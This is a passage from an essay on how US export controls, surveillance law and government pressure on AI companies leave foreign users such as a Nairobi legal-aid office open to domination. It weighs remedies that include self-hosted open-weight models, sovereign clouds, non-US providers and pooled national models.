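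Sanctions are easier to contest. If the United States put the office on a sanctions list, the office could ask the Treasury Department to remove it and then sue under the 1946 Act. Judges defer heavily to the Treasury, which can show them classified evidence that the office never sees. But the Treasury must still defend its reasons to a judge who can reject them.

### Legion's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's American customers, Legion LegalTech of San Jose, California, challenged the June directive. Its drafting and case-management tools for lawyers depend on Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), its developers include Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. On 23 June Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel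 the directive, and planned to ask for a temporary block while the case went on. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential".

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the government had exceeded the 2018 Act. According to the Harvard Law Review, Legion's complaint also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials. The journal suggests a further defence, that the export regulations exempt widely disseminated software. This defence seems to suit an app that millions of people have downloaded better than it suits Fable 5, since Anthropic had given the public access to the model but never a copy.

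The court never ruled on any of this. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued, and Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on 7 July that the company had dropped its claims. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by her firm, Spencer Fane. Her complaints about warning and process are fair, but she overstates the point about evidence, since officials had a demonstration of some kind, though its importance was in dispute.

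Legion might have been able to continue its case. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man pursue his case over the no-fly list after the government had taken him off it, because the government hadn't shown that it wouldn't put him back on. Lutnick had expressly reserved the right to reimpose the controls. But a company that has its product back has little reason to keep paying lawyers just to get a ruling. The restriction lasted 18 days, and if later ones are equally short, the government could keep imposing them without a court ever deciding whether it has the power to do so.

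Legion's case would have helped foreigners if it had succeeded, because it asked the court to cancel the entire directive. The Canadian developers had an advocate of sorts in an American employer that needed their work, but the Nairobi office has no such employer.

### The redress court for Europeans

Europeans can complain about American surveillance through a procedure that Kenyans and Indians can't use. It exists largely because of Max Schrems, an Austrian who objected to Facebook sending his data to the United States. In 2015 and 2020 the European Union's highest court ruled in his favour and struck down two successive arrangements for transferring Europeans' data to American companies. It struck down the second partly because Europeans had no independent body to hear their complaints about American intelligence agencies.

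Much transatlantic business depended on those transfers. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limits electronic spying to what is necessary and proportionate, whatever the target's nationality, and sets up a process for complaints. The attorney general then created the Data Protection Review Court.

A German who suspects that an American agency has unlawfully collected her chats first complains to a data protection authority in Germany, which forwards the complaint to an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. If she isn't satisfied with the outcome, she can ask three judges of the Data Protection Review Court to review it. A special advocate with access to secret material argues for her interests. The judges can order the agency to remedy a violation, for example by deleting data.

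She doesn't have to prove that anyone collected her data, a requirement that defeats many ordinary lawsuits. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to section 702 because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who sued couldn't show that the government was about to intercept their communications.

But the German never learns whether she was right, because the court tells everyone the same thing, that it either found no violation or ordered a remedy. The court is also part of the executive branch. The attorney general appoints its judges from outside the government and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct, but a president could revoke the order that authorizes the whole procedure.

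Philippe Latombe, the French MP who later called the June shutdown proof of a kill switch, asked the European Union's General Court to annul the 2023 decision that accepted these arrangements. In September 2025 the General Court ruled against him and found the American court independent enough. He appealed that October. The General Court assessed the arrangements as they stood in 2023, so it did not consider an important later change to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which the executive order asks to review the complaints procedure every year. In January 2025 President Trump removed the board's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to do its normal work.

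On Pettit's test, this is real but very limited contestation. It covers intelligence collection but not criminal warrants or cutoffs, and it is open only to people from places the attorney general has designated: the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

### Companies and governments as champions

An American company can assert constitutional rights that its foreign users lack. Anthropic did so in March 2026, when it sued over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Anthropic told the court that the government's actions jeopardised "hundreds of millions of dollars" in private business in the near term, and that Trump's ban on Claude exceeded any authority Congress had given him. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that dozens of researchers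 from OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in a joint letter to the court.

The company was more conciliatory about the June directive, which hurt foreign users far more directly. When The Next Web asked about Legion's lawsuit, Anthropic referred to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration" for working towards a quick solution. Cooperating may well have been the fastest way to get the models back. But a company decides whether to sue or negotiate according to its own interests, and Anthropic was already fighting the same administration in two courts. The Stimson Center notes concerns that officials could use reviews and export controls to punish companies that displease them. If that risk is real, a company will hesitate to sue on behalf of customers in a country such as Kenya.

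The user's own government can also object. In September 2026, after the June directive had ended, the White House asked developers to withhold unreleased models from Britain's safety testers. It reversed itself in October after a British minister lobbied Washington, but the reversal depended on the administration's willingness to listen. The European Union did better over surveillance. It obtained a standing procedure open to individuals, because its courts could disrupt a flow of data that American companies needed. Kenya can't put comparable pressure on the United States by itself.

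Users of Chinese models have less help in challenging the state. China's Administrative Litigation Law lets foreigners sue Chinese officials on much the same terms as citizens, but it excludes acts of state in fields such as defence and foreign affairs. A Kenyan who thought a Chinese agency had taken her chats from DeepSeek would have no equivalent of the European complaints procedure, and DeepSeek would be unlikely to challenge the agency for her.

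### Republican theories beyond the state

These gaps are not peculiar to AI. Republican philosophers have been arguing for some time about how anyone could control power that crosses borders.

Pettit concentrates on relations between states. According to Linger's *Resisting the Global Leviathan* (2017), Pettit called in "A Republican Law of Peoples" (2010) for global rules to discipline powerful states, and for weaker states to form blocs against them. The European Union's success over surveillance is roughly what such a bloc could achieve. In *Just Freedom* (2014), Pettit put more weight on multilateral agreements that would protect every state's independence.

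Linger uses one of Pettit's own arguments against this plan. A master's vow never to interfere doesn't free his slave, because he can break the vow, just as a state can break an agreement it has signed. Linger concludes that people need an independent authority above the states. His criticism of promises is sound, and it applies to Lutnick's withdrawal of the June controls as much as to any treaty. But no such authority exists, and the United States is unlikely to submit its export controls to one. Somebody would also need to control a world authority strong enough to overrule Washington.

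Linger's other objection, which fits AI more closely, is that Pettit neglects power that bypasses a state and reaches individuals directly. Linger calls this *individualised transnational domination*. If a country closed its borders to all Muslims, or to everyone with blue eyes, it would control people across the world without coercing any particular government. Lutnick's order against "any foreign person" likewise reached individuals directly.

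James Bohman's *Democracy Across Borders* (2007) offers a remedy for this kind of domination. As Linger describes it, Bohman would spread power across many overlapping publics and let citizens in any of them start a deliberation. The Nairobi office could then put a question on the agenda, such as why the criteria for trusted partners are secret, before officials had decided anything about Kenya, instead of only being able to complain about a decision afterward. Linger objects that Bohman's scheme doesn't ensure that each country can still protect its people from domination at home.

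In *Republicanism and Global Justice*, Laborde argues that republicans have good reason to curb the global inequalities that underlie "capability-denying domination". Kenyan users depend on American models partly because training a rival costs more than Kenya could reasonably spend. A tribunal in Washington would make that dependence safer but wouldn't reduce it. In *What is a Free State?*, Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni add that globalisation has given states and companies new ways to dominate other states.

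### The user and her state

The American government may dominate the Nairobi office, the Kenyan state or both. One way to tell is to ask whose options the American government can make worse.

If American officials read the office's drafts or close its account, the office has worse options for how to work, though Kenya's parliament can still pass the same laws. But if the American government threatened to cut off every user in Kenya unless the country dropped a tax on American technology companies, it would be attaching a penalty to a choice that only the Kenyan state can make.

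Gädeke's *The Domination of States* (2016) explains why dominating a group doesn't reduce to dominating its members. Some choices belong to groups. Only an orchestra can choose to play Mahler's fifth symphony, and only a state can choose to provide free health care. The members of a dominated group may all be able to plan their own lives securely and still lack freedom in what they decide together. A dominated state may even give up a plan before anyone objects, because it expects a more powerful state to disapprove.

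There is no well-documented case of the US government using access to AI models to pressure another government, but it has used trade this way. In June 2025, Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. The more a country's businesses and public services rely on American models, the more pressure a similar threat over access would put on its government.

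The Kenyan government at least has to face its voters. The implications are less clear if the user's state is undemocratic. Suppose a translator in Hanoi relies on Claude. Vietnam is a one-party state, so its citizens can't vote the Communist Party out of power.

Pettit would give Vietnam's government a weaker claim against foreign domination than Kenya's. He thinks only representative states, which are fit to speak for their people, can claim non-domination in their own right. The people of an oppressive state still have a claim as a people, but protecting the state might only help it oppress them. He calls it "madness" to treat an oppressive state's freedom from outside domination as an ideal, and he thinks dominating such a state can sometimes serve its people.

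Gädeke rejects this two-class system. She argues that whoever dominates an undemocratic state also dominates its people, at least in their power to constitute a state. If outsiders can decide what happens to the Vietnamese state, the Vietnamese have less control over what might replace it. She also rejects the idea that good effects could make up for this, because domination is a continuing relation in which one party depends on the other's will, rather than a series of acts, some of them beneficial. If Washington used the threat of a cutoff to get a dissident out of prison, that would do some good, but everyone in Vietnam who relied on the model would still depend on Washington's will.

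Gädeke's argument is the stronger one on model access, because a cutoff affects the translator directly. The translator's complaint against the United States doesn't go through her own government, so it can't depend on whether that government is democratic. Democracy does affect who can speak for her. The Vietnamese government might protest on her behalf, or it might welcome the loss of a chatbot that discusses its political prisoners. Giving it a say over access would give her no control, and could leave her under the power of two governments instead of one.

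### The Nairobi office under the three tests

The table applies the three tests to the Nairobi office's use of a hosted American model. Data orders have two rows because the office has much more protection from criminal investigators than from intelligence agencies.

| Route | Can the office share control or contest? (Pettit) | Do effective public rules bind officials? (Lovett) | Must officials give reasons and act proportionately? |
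|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal warrant for its drafts | Mostly no. A judge must approve, but hears only the government, and only the company can object in advance. | Yes. The statute is public, and a judge enforces it. | Largely. Agents must show probable cause and say what they are looking for. |
| Intelligence collection | No. The office won't know about it, and Kenyans can't use the redress court. | Partly. The law is public and a court approves the procedures, but "foreign intelligence" is broad and officials pick the targets. | On paper. The 2022 order requires proportion, but no Kenyan can have a judge check it. |
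| Cutoff by export control | No. The office has no vote and no hearing, and ordinary judicial review is excluded. | No. An unpublished letter can change the rule overnight. | No. The June directive gave no public reasons and covered every foreigner. |
| Say over who gets new models | No. There is no known way for a Kenyan office to apply or appeal. | No. The criteria are secret, and the White House denies that companies need permission. | Partly. A short head start for defenders is reasonable, but nobody explains who is left off the list. |
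| Pressure on what the model says | No. The office can't tell whether pressure changed an answer, and probably has no constitutional claim. | Partly. The conditions for federal purchases are public, but threats against a company follow no such rules. | Partly. The purchasing order gives reasons, but a judge found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic unlawfully. |

Pettit and Lovett disagree most sharply on the warrant row, where Lovett's verdict is more convincing. A judge who can refuse the agents a warrant is a real obstacle, and warning a suspected fraudster before searching his account would make little sense. The office could reasonably ask for notice afterwards and a way to complain.

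Neither test measures how much power officials have, so the last row looks worse than it is. American officials have only weak means of changing what a public model tells a Kenyan, and the office would lose little if they kept them. The cutoff row deserves the most concern, since officials have already used that power and the office has no protection under any of the tests.

Some of these answers could change without a treaty or a new world authority. The attorney general could designate Kenya for the redress court, giving the office a way to contest intelligence collection. But Biden's order allows this only if designation serves American interests and Kenya's surveillance law adequately protects Americans' data, so the office's right to complain about the United States would depend partly on how Kenya's government treats Americans' data.

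## What leaving or self-hosting would protect against

The legal-aid office in Nairobi can't get Kenya designated for the redress court, but it can choose which model it uses and where that model runs. These choices can weaken some of the four conditions for domination at one remove, but no available remedy weakens all four. The conditions are the firm's capacity to affect the office, the government's command over the firm, the office's dependence, and the lack of control over how the government uses its power.

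### Encryption keys

A customer who stores files with a cloud company can encrypt them with a key that the company never has. If a court then orders the company to hand over the files, the company can produce only scrambled data. Many cloud companies let customers "manage" a key that sits on the company's own servers, but this doesn't give the same protection, because a court can order the company to use any key it can access.

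Prompts are harder to protect because a language model can't process them under ordinary encryption. The office's letter about an eviction therefore has to exist in readable form on the company's machines, if only for a few seconds, and a surveillance order could require the company to copy it then. In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, accepted encryption as protection for backups if the foreign provider doesn't have the key. But it could think of no effective technical safeguard for data that a foreign cloud company needs to read.

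Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a large model. Some newer chips decrypt data only inside a sealed area that the server's operator can't read, and Apple has built a service for its own models on this principle. The user must then trust the chip's maker and check that the server is running the expected software.

More simply, the company can agree not to keep prompts, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for some business customers. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, but the order did not apply to businesses with such an agreement. Keys and deletion both make the company less able to disclose data. Neither prevents a cutoff, since a company can close an account without being able to read its files.

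### American models in sovereign clouds

Cloud companies also sell *sovereign clouds*, which are data centres in the customer's own country or region, often run by a local partner. According to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, the French defence company Thales signed a partnership with Google in May 2026 for a sovereign cloud in Germany, and Telefónica signed a similar one for Spain. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* that companies selling sovereignty as a product may get to define it on their own terms.

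The protection depends on who can access the data. Singh and Sengupta point out that a rule requiring data to stay in a country doesn't stop foreign companies from managing it there, and American law reaches any data that an American company controls. If a German operator runs the machines and the American supplier has no access, an order to the supplier won't produce the data. But keeping the machines in Germany gives little protection if the supplier's engineers in Seattle can log in to fix faults.

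A sovereign cloud does much less against a cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses using Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them in June when everyone else did, because Anthropic had a duty to comply whichever platform served the customer. Moving a model abroad could strengthen the government's legal position. Lawyers doubt that using a hosted model is an export, but sending its weights to Frankfurt would plainly be one. Austria's proposal, described in *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026), faces the same problem, because Anthropic might need Washington's permission to bring its best models.

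### Promises and blocking laws

Some companies promise to resist their own government. In April 2025 Microsoft said it would go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and would write that commitment into its contracts with European governments. Such a promise slightly weakens a government's power to command the company, because officials must expect a lawsuit. But the company will still comply if it loses, and it may have to comply during the case. Anthropic switched off its models within hours because the penalties for defiance included prison.

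Microsoft also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if an American order stopped it from serving them. This is a stronger protection than the promise to sue, because the partners could act without Microsoft. No leading American developer is known to have deposited the weights of its best models abroad on similar terms.

A foreign government can instead forbid companies to obey American orders. A European law of 1996 bars companies in the EU from complying with certain American sanctions, and in 2018 the EU extended it to the sanctions President Trump had reimposed on Iran. SWIFT, the bank messaging system, is based in Belgium and subject to that law, but in November 2018 it suspended several Iranian banks anyway. Such laws do not bind American judges. In 1987 the Supreme Court held that a French ban on supplying evidence for foreign lawsuits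 did not stop an American court from ordering companies to produce it.

Blocking laws work by threatening a company with a penalty for obeying a foreign order, so they fail when the penalty for disobeying the order is worse. They might still succeed in a marginal case, such as an American order that has doubtful legal authority and carries a small fine. They would not help someone waiting for a new model that a company had held back at the US government's informal request, because there would be no order to block.

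### A provider in another country

Mistral, a French developer, is the alternative Europeans mention most often. If a French ministry uses Mistral's models on Mistral's servers, the US government cannot simply order the developer to cut the ministry off. But Mistral depends on the United States in other ways. CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT z Paříže se přejmenoval a do kasy přiteklo 72 miliard* reports that Nvidia supplies the chips for Mistral's French and Swedish data centres. It also reports that Mistral signed a deal worth billions with Microsoft in July, under which those centres will also serve Microsoft's cloud customers. An American export ban could stop Mistral from buying the next generation of chips, though it wouldn't switch off those already installed.

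Mistral's models are also weaker. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, admitted in the summer that the company did not yet have the best language models, though he said it was closing the gap.

If it switched to Mistral, the Nairobi office would exchange one foreign government for another. Ереро's *Макрон издигна водещият европейки конкурент на OpenAI* describes how closely Mistral has worked with President Emmanuel Macron, who offered to call large French companies on its behalf, and notes that France's public investment bank was an early investor. Kenyans have no vote in France either, though none of this shows that France would abuse its position.

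The office could use both an American and a French provider, so that neither government alone could leave it without a model. But sending client files to both providers would expose the files to two governments.

Switching takes work too. Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, lists what an essential service may have to do when it leaves a cloud provider, including rewriting applications, moving large datasets and retraining staff. A lawyer who pastes facts into a chat window can switch in an afternoon, but a hospital that has built its records system around one model can't. Tran says a service has *retained option value* if, after such a commitment, an alternative is still technically, contractually and organisationally feasible. An untested second provider adds little of this value.

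### Running an open-weight model

Running an open-weight model on the office's own machines is the best available protection against disclosure and cutoffs, because the developer can then neither hand over the office's data nor cut off its access.

Self-hosting protects less against steering, because trained-in behaviour comes with the weights. But officials abroad can't alter the office's copy later, so the office can test it once and rely on the results.

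The copy doesn't improve either, so if Chinese companies stopped publishing new weights, landlords' lawyers could switch to better models while the office kept its old one.

Open-weight models were already somewhat behind in 2026, though estimates of the gap vary. In October 2025 Epoch AI put it at about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts told the White House in June 2026 that Chinese open-weight models were "only months behind" the best American ones. They were asking the White House to lift the restrictions on Anthropic, so they had a reason to present the gap as small.

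Averages also hide large differences between tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3's hacking skills in July 2026. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached 28.5. Kimi completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. In a separate test on 41 flaws in a browser's software, Kimi never managed the most serious kind of break-in, while the most capable closed models averaged 20. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. The difference would still be noticeable to a network defender, but probably not to someone drafting a letter to a landlord.

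The other obstacle is hardware, since Kimi's developer recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same price per chip, 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. A ministry could afford this, but the Nairobi office would have to choose a much smaller model or rent hardware.

Washington could still reach a self-hosted model if it ran on servers rented from an American cloud company. In July 2026, after reports that the US administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, a trade group representing 179 founders and companies urged it to preserve access. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that governments should store the weights themselves and own enough hardware to run them,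 because a download site can shut down as easily as a chatbot service.

### The remedies compared

The table includes two remedies that only governments can arrange, guaranteed access and a model shared by several countries.

| Remedy | Main condition it weakens | Disclosure | Cutoff | Access to new models | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-US provider | US command | Helps, unless US law also reaches the provider | Helps against Washington only | Avoids the American list, but the models may be weaker | Exchanges one government's influence for another's |
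| Open-weight model run locally | Capacity | Strong protection | Strong protection for the copy held | None, and there may be no successor | Trained-in behaviour stays, but nobody abroad can change it |
| US model in a sovereign cloud | Capacity, if the supplier has no access | Depends on who can open the data | Weak | None | Weak |
| Customer-held keys | Capacity | Good for stored files, poor for prompts | None | None | None |
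| Promise to fight orders | Command, slightly | May delay or narrow an order | May delay one | None | None |
| Blocking law | Command | Helps if its penalties are severe enough | The same | None | None |
| Access guarantee | Lack of control, if someone outside can enforce it | None, unless it covers data | Potentially strong | Potentially strong | None |
| Pooled regional model | Command and dependence | Good if it runs in the region | Good, apart from the supply of chips | Provides its own successors, probably behind the leaders | The partner governments could steer it |

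### What national programmes have bought

Few countries could train a leading model of their own. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model in 2026 and $1 billion to $3 billion for one in late 2027. The cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a country that matched a $300 million run this year would need more than $1 billion to match the leading run next year. But matching last year's performance gets cheaper, since better methods halve the computing power needed about every eight months.

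Over 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have funded computing power under their own control, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight models and an agreement with the United States for a huge data-centre campus, but the chips are American, and in return it accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

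The European Union hopes to raise €200 billion for AI, including funding for four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each. SpaceXAI already has about 550,000 at one site, Colossus 2.

Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that a model from Cosine, a London company, will run entirely inside customers' own systems and should be ready by the end of 2026. If it works as promised, an American order couldn't take it away from a British bank. Cosine calls the model "frontier", but Woodward and Rogoyski say that Britain is not buying parity with the leaders. The government has given Cosine time on Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI supercomputer, which draws about 5 megawatts. A single cluster for training a leading model draws 25 to 35 times as much.

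Even spending on AI independence tends to involve American companies. In an index by the Center for a New American Security, about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

Countries could pool their money to build an AI model. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states*, an opinion article, points to Airbus, through which several European countries built aircraft that none could have built alone. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU start a similar club for AI with countries such as Canada, India and Japan. Airbus suggests that sharing the cost can work, but it took decades to catch up with Boeing, and AI models become outdated within months. The members would also need rules about who can switch the model off. Without a veto over that decision, a small member would depend on the large ones much as it now depends on Washington.

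### Woodward and Rogoyski's strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that nearly every country will keep using foreign models. They recommend that each government hold open weights, own enough computing power to run them for its most important services, and regularly practise switching to them. They estimate that this computing power would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million more. They also recommend that organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from the two countries that produce leading models, in addition to the open-weight fallback. Small countries can share computing centres, but every country needs people who can test and run the models it obtains.

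With these layers in place, a country would still have models after an order like the one in June, though worse ones. The layers reduce dependence, but the US government would keep its power to give such orders.

Another layer addresses command and control directly. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, including published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies if the producer breaks its word. These guarantees would be hard to enforce. Winter-Levy (2026) notes in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries less than two weeks before the June directive. No treaty backed the company's offer, but a treaty without a court or a credible penalty might not have lasted much longer.

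Guarantees also require something in return. ECFR notes that the United States has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain.

### Satellites and encryption

Woodward and Rogoyski compare access to AI with satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal from its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Together, these systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

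Galileo is a good example of governments paying to escape a power that might never have been used against them, but it is a less reliable guide to what a European AI model would achieve. A navigation system that works today will still work in ten years if someone maintains it, whereas a model that was excellent in 2026 may be obsolete by 2028. Phones also use several satellite systems at once without their owners noticing, while few organisations can switch between AI models that easily.

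The other precedent is encryption. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers still published the methods and programmers shared the software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. Open weights can spread in the same way, but hosted models can't because customers never receive a copy. The order in June took effect the same evening. Encryption also ran on an ordinary computer, while the largest open-weight models need a room full of chips. Woodward and Rogoyski think that controls on AI may eventually fail too, but that a country shut out for months or years would suffer in the meantime.

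### Responses to the June shutdown

Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, soon complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting, and the European Commission said the controls should not be discriminatory, according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). In the autumn, 20 countries and the EU issued a joint statement calling for measures to control frontier models. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) notes that the statement was only a call to action and that Britain did not sign it.

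There is less evidence of actual switching. 商傳媒's *美國限 Anthropic AI 促歐洲自主 Mistral AI 估值上看200億* (2026) reports that France announced it would speed up its AI strategy, including a tool for public servants based on Mistral's models, and that its domestic intelligence agency chose the French company ChapsVision to replace the American firm Palantir. But Palantir sells data-analysis software, and an intelligence agency had reasons to want a French supplier well before June.

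Mistral also raised €3 billion from investors in September. AWP's *Mistral sammelt 3 Milliarden Euro für KI-Expansion ein* lists Samsung as the lead investor and Nvidia among the others, and reports that Mistral has more than 125 large customers. The investors are betting that customers will want alternatives to American models, but the funding doesn't show how many have switched.

Much of what looks like a response to the directive began before it. The European Commission had already proposed its technological sovereignty package. In Reuters' *US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models. They were adding suppliers while keeping the American ones. Raconteur's experts thought most European businesses still cared more about performance and price than about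 sovereignty.

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, see a bigger shift. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the shutdown, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. They say this was no coincidence. The marketing may well have been a response, but training a large model takes much longer than a day or two. They also report that on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose between models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. But that rise was under way before June, and OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch.

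Anthropic's sales to businesses were still rising on 18 June, according to Begeek's *Une crise politique qui ne freine pas la croissance d’Anthropic* (2026). Six days is too short for large companies to change suppliers, so this is weak evidence of what foreign customers did later.

### From one foreign government to another

James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects customers who want to escape American policy to end up with Chinese models, because he thinks they won't turn to Europe. If he is right, many users who leave may only change which government has power over them.

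That is true of anyone who moves to a chatbot that a Chinese company hosts in China, but much less true of someone who downloads the weights. Orange told Reuters that running a Chinese model on European machines is like buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The comparison works for data and cutoffs, since the developer can't see what users type or take the model back. It works less well for content, because a buyer can see the whole painting, while a model's answers may contain opinions on subjects nobody has tested yet.

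Mistral now hosts GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so a customer can use a Chinese model from a French provider on American chips. China can influence what the model says and whether a successor is released, France can order Mistral to disclose data or cut off service, and the United States can limit the supply of future chips. Each government has less power over this customer than the United States has over someone who uses only Claude, but the customer is now exposed to three governments.

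### The user's own state

A national model may also give the user's own government more power over her. It could get her chats by ordering a local company to hand them over, instead of needing help from an American one. Because it can also arrest her, she is in more danger if it reads her prompts than if the US government does. A Vietnamese dissident, for example, would be unwise to switch from Claude to a chatbot hosted by a state company in Hanoi.

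Yew and colleagues quote a warning that governments may use the language of digital sovereignty "to disguise ambitions to intensify control". Tran cites research finding that EU debates on AI sovereignty emphasized competitiveness and independence from foreign jurisdictions more than citizens' control over their own digital lives.

In a democracy the exchange may still be worthwhile, because a Kenyan can vote against her government, sue it and complain to her own newspapers, and she can do little of this in the United States. But this helps her only if courts and rules bind the officials who run the national model. Tran's test is whether evidence of a mistake can reach someone with the authority to correct it. A model on the legal-aid office's own computer avoids much of the problem, because neither government can get the drafts by asking a hosting company.

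### Mutual dependence

The last objection is that countries would do better to make the United States depend on them. Winter-Levy argues that a position in the AI supply chain could make Washington reluctant to cut a country off, and that such leverage is valuable almost regardless of how technology develops. The Netherlands has such a position through ASML, whose machines make the most advanced chips, and Taiwan through the factories that use those machines. If the United States cut off Dutch users, the Dutch government could threaten to retaliate.

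Singh and Sengupta give a mathematical version of the case for remaining connected. A government chooses a level of openness *O*, from 0 for isolation to 1 for full integration. Openness brings benefits of *g* ln(1 + *kO*), which grow more slowly as *O* rises, and it exposes the country to outside pressure at a cost of *pO*. The government gives sovereignty a weight of *α*, the benefits of openness 1 − *α*, and risk *λ*. The best level is where a little more openness adds as much benefit as cost:

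*O* = (1 − *α*)*g* / (*λp*) − 1/*k*

For illustration, if *α* is 0.5, *g* is 1 and *k* is 4, the best level of dependence is 0.25 when *λp* is 1, but 0.75 when *λp* is 0.5. So a country that can make dependence half as dangerous should depend more. But the formula treats exposure as a harm that enough prosperity can outweigh. A republican would dispute this, since a rich country can still be at another's mercy.

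Leverage may not make dependence safer. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, calls access deals and mutual dependence the allies' best chance, but he doubts that any economic incentive constrains the present administration. He thinks officials barely considered allies before the June shutdown. A threat of retaliation can't deter officials who haven't thought about whom they are hurting, though it might make them reverse the order sooner.

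Users also depend on their governments for leverage, and only some governments have it. Kenya has no equivalent of ASML, and the Dutch government might not use its influence to help a few users whom Washington had sanctioned. A fallback makes bargaining power more useful to countries that have some, because a government that can manage without American models for a few months can refuse a bad deal.
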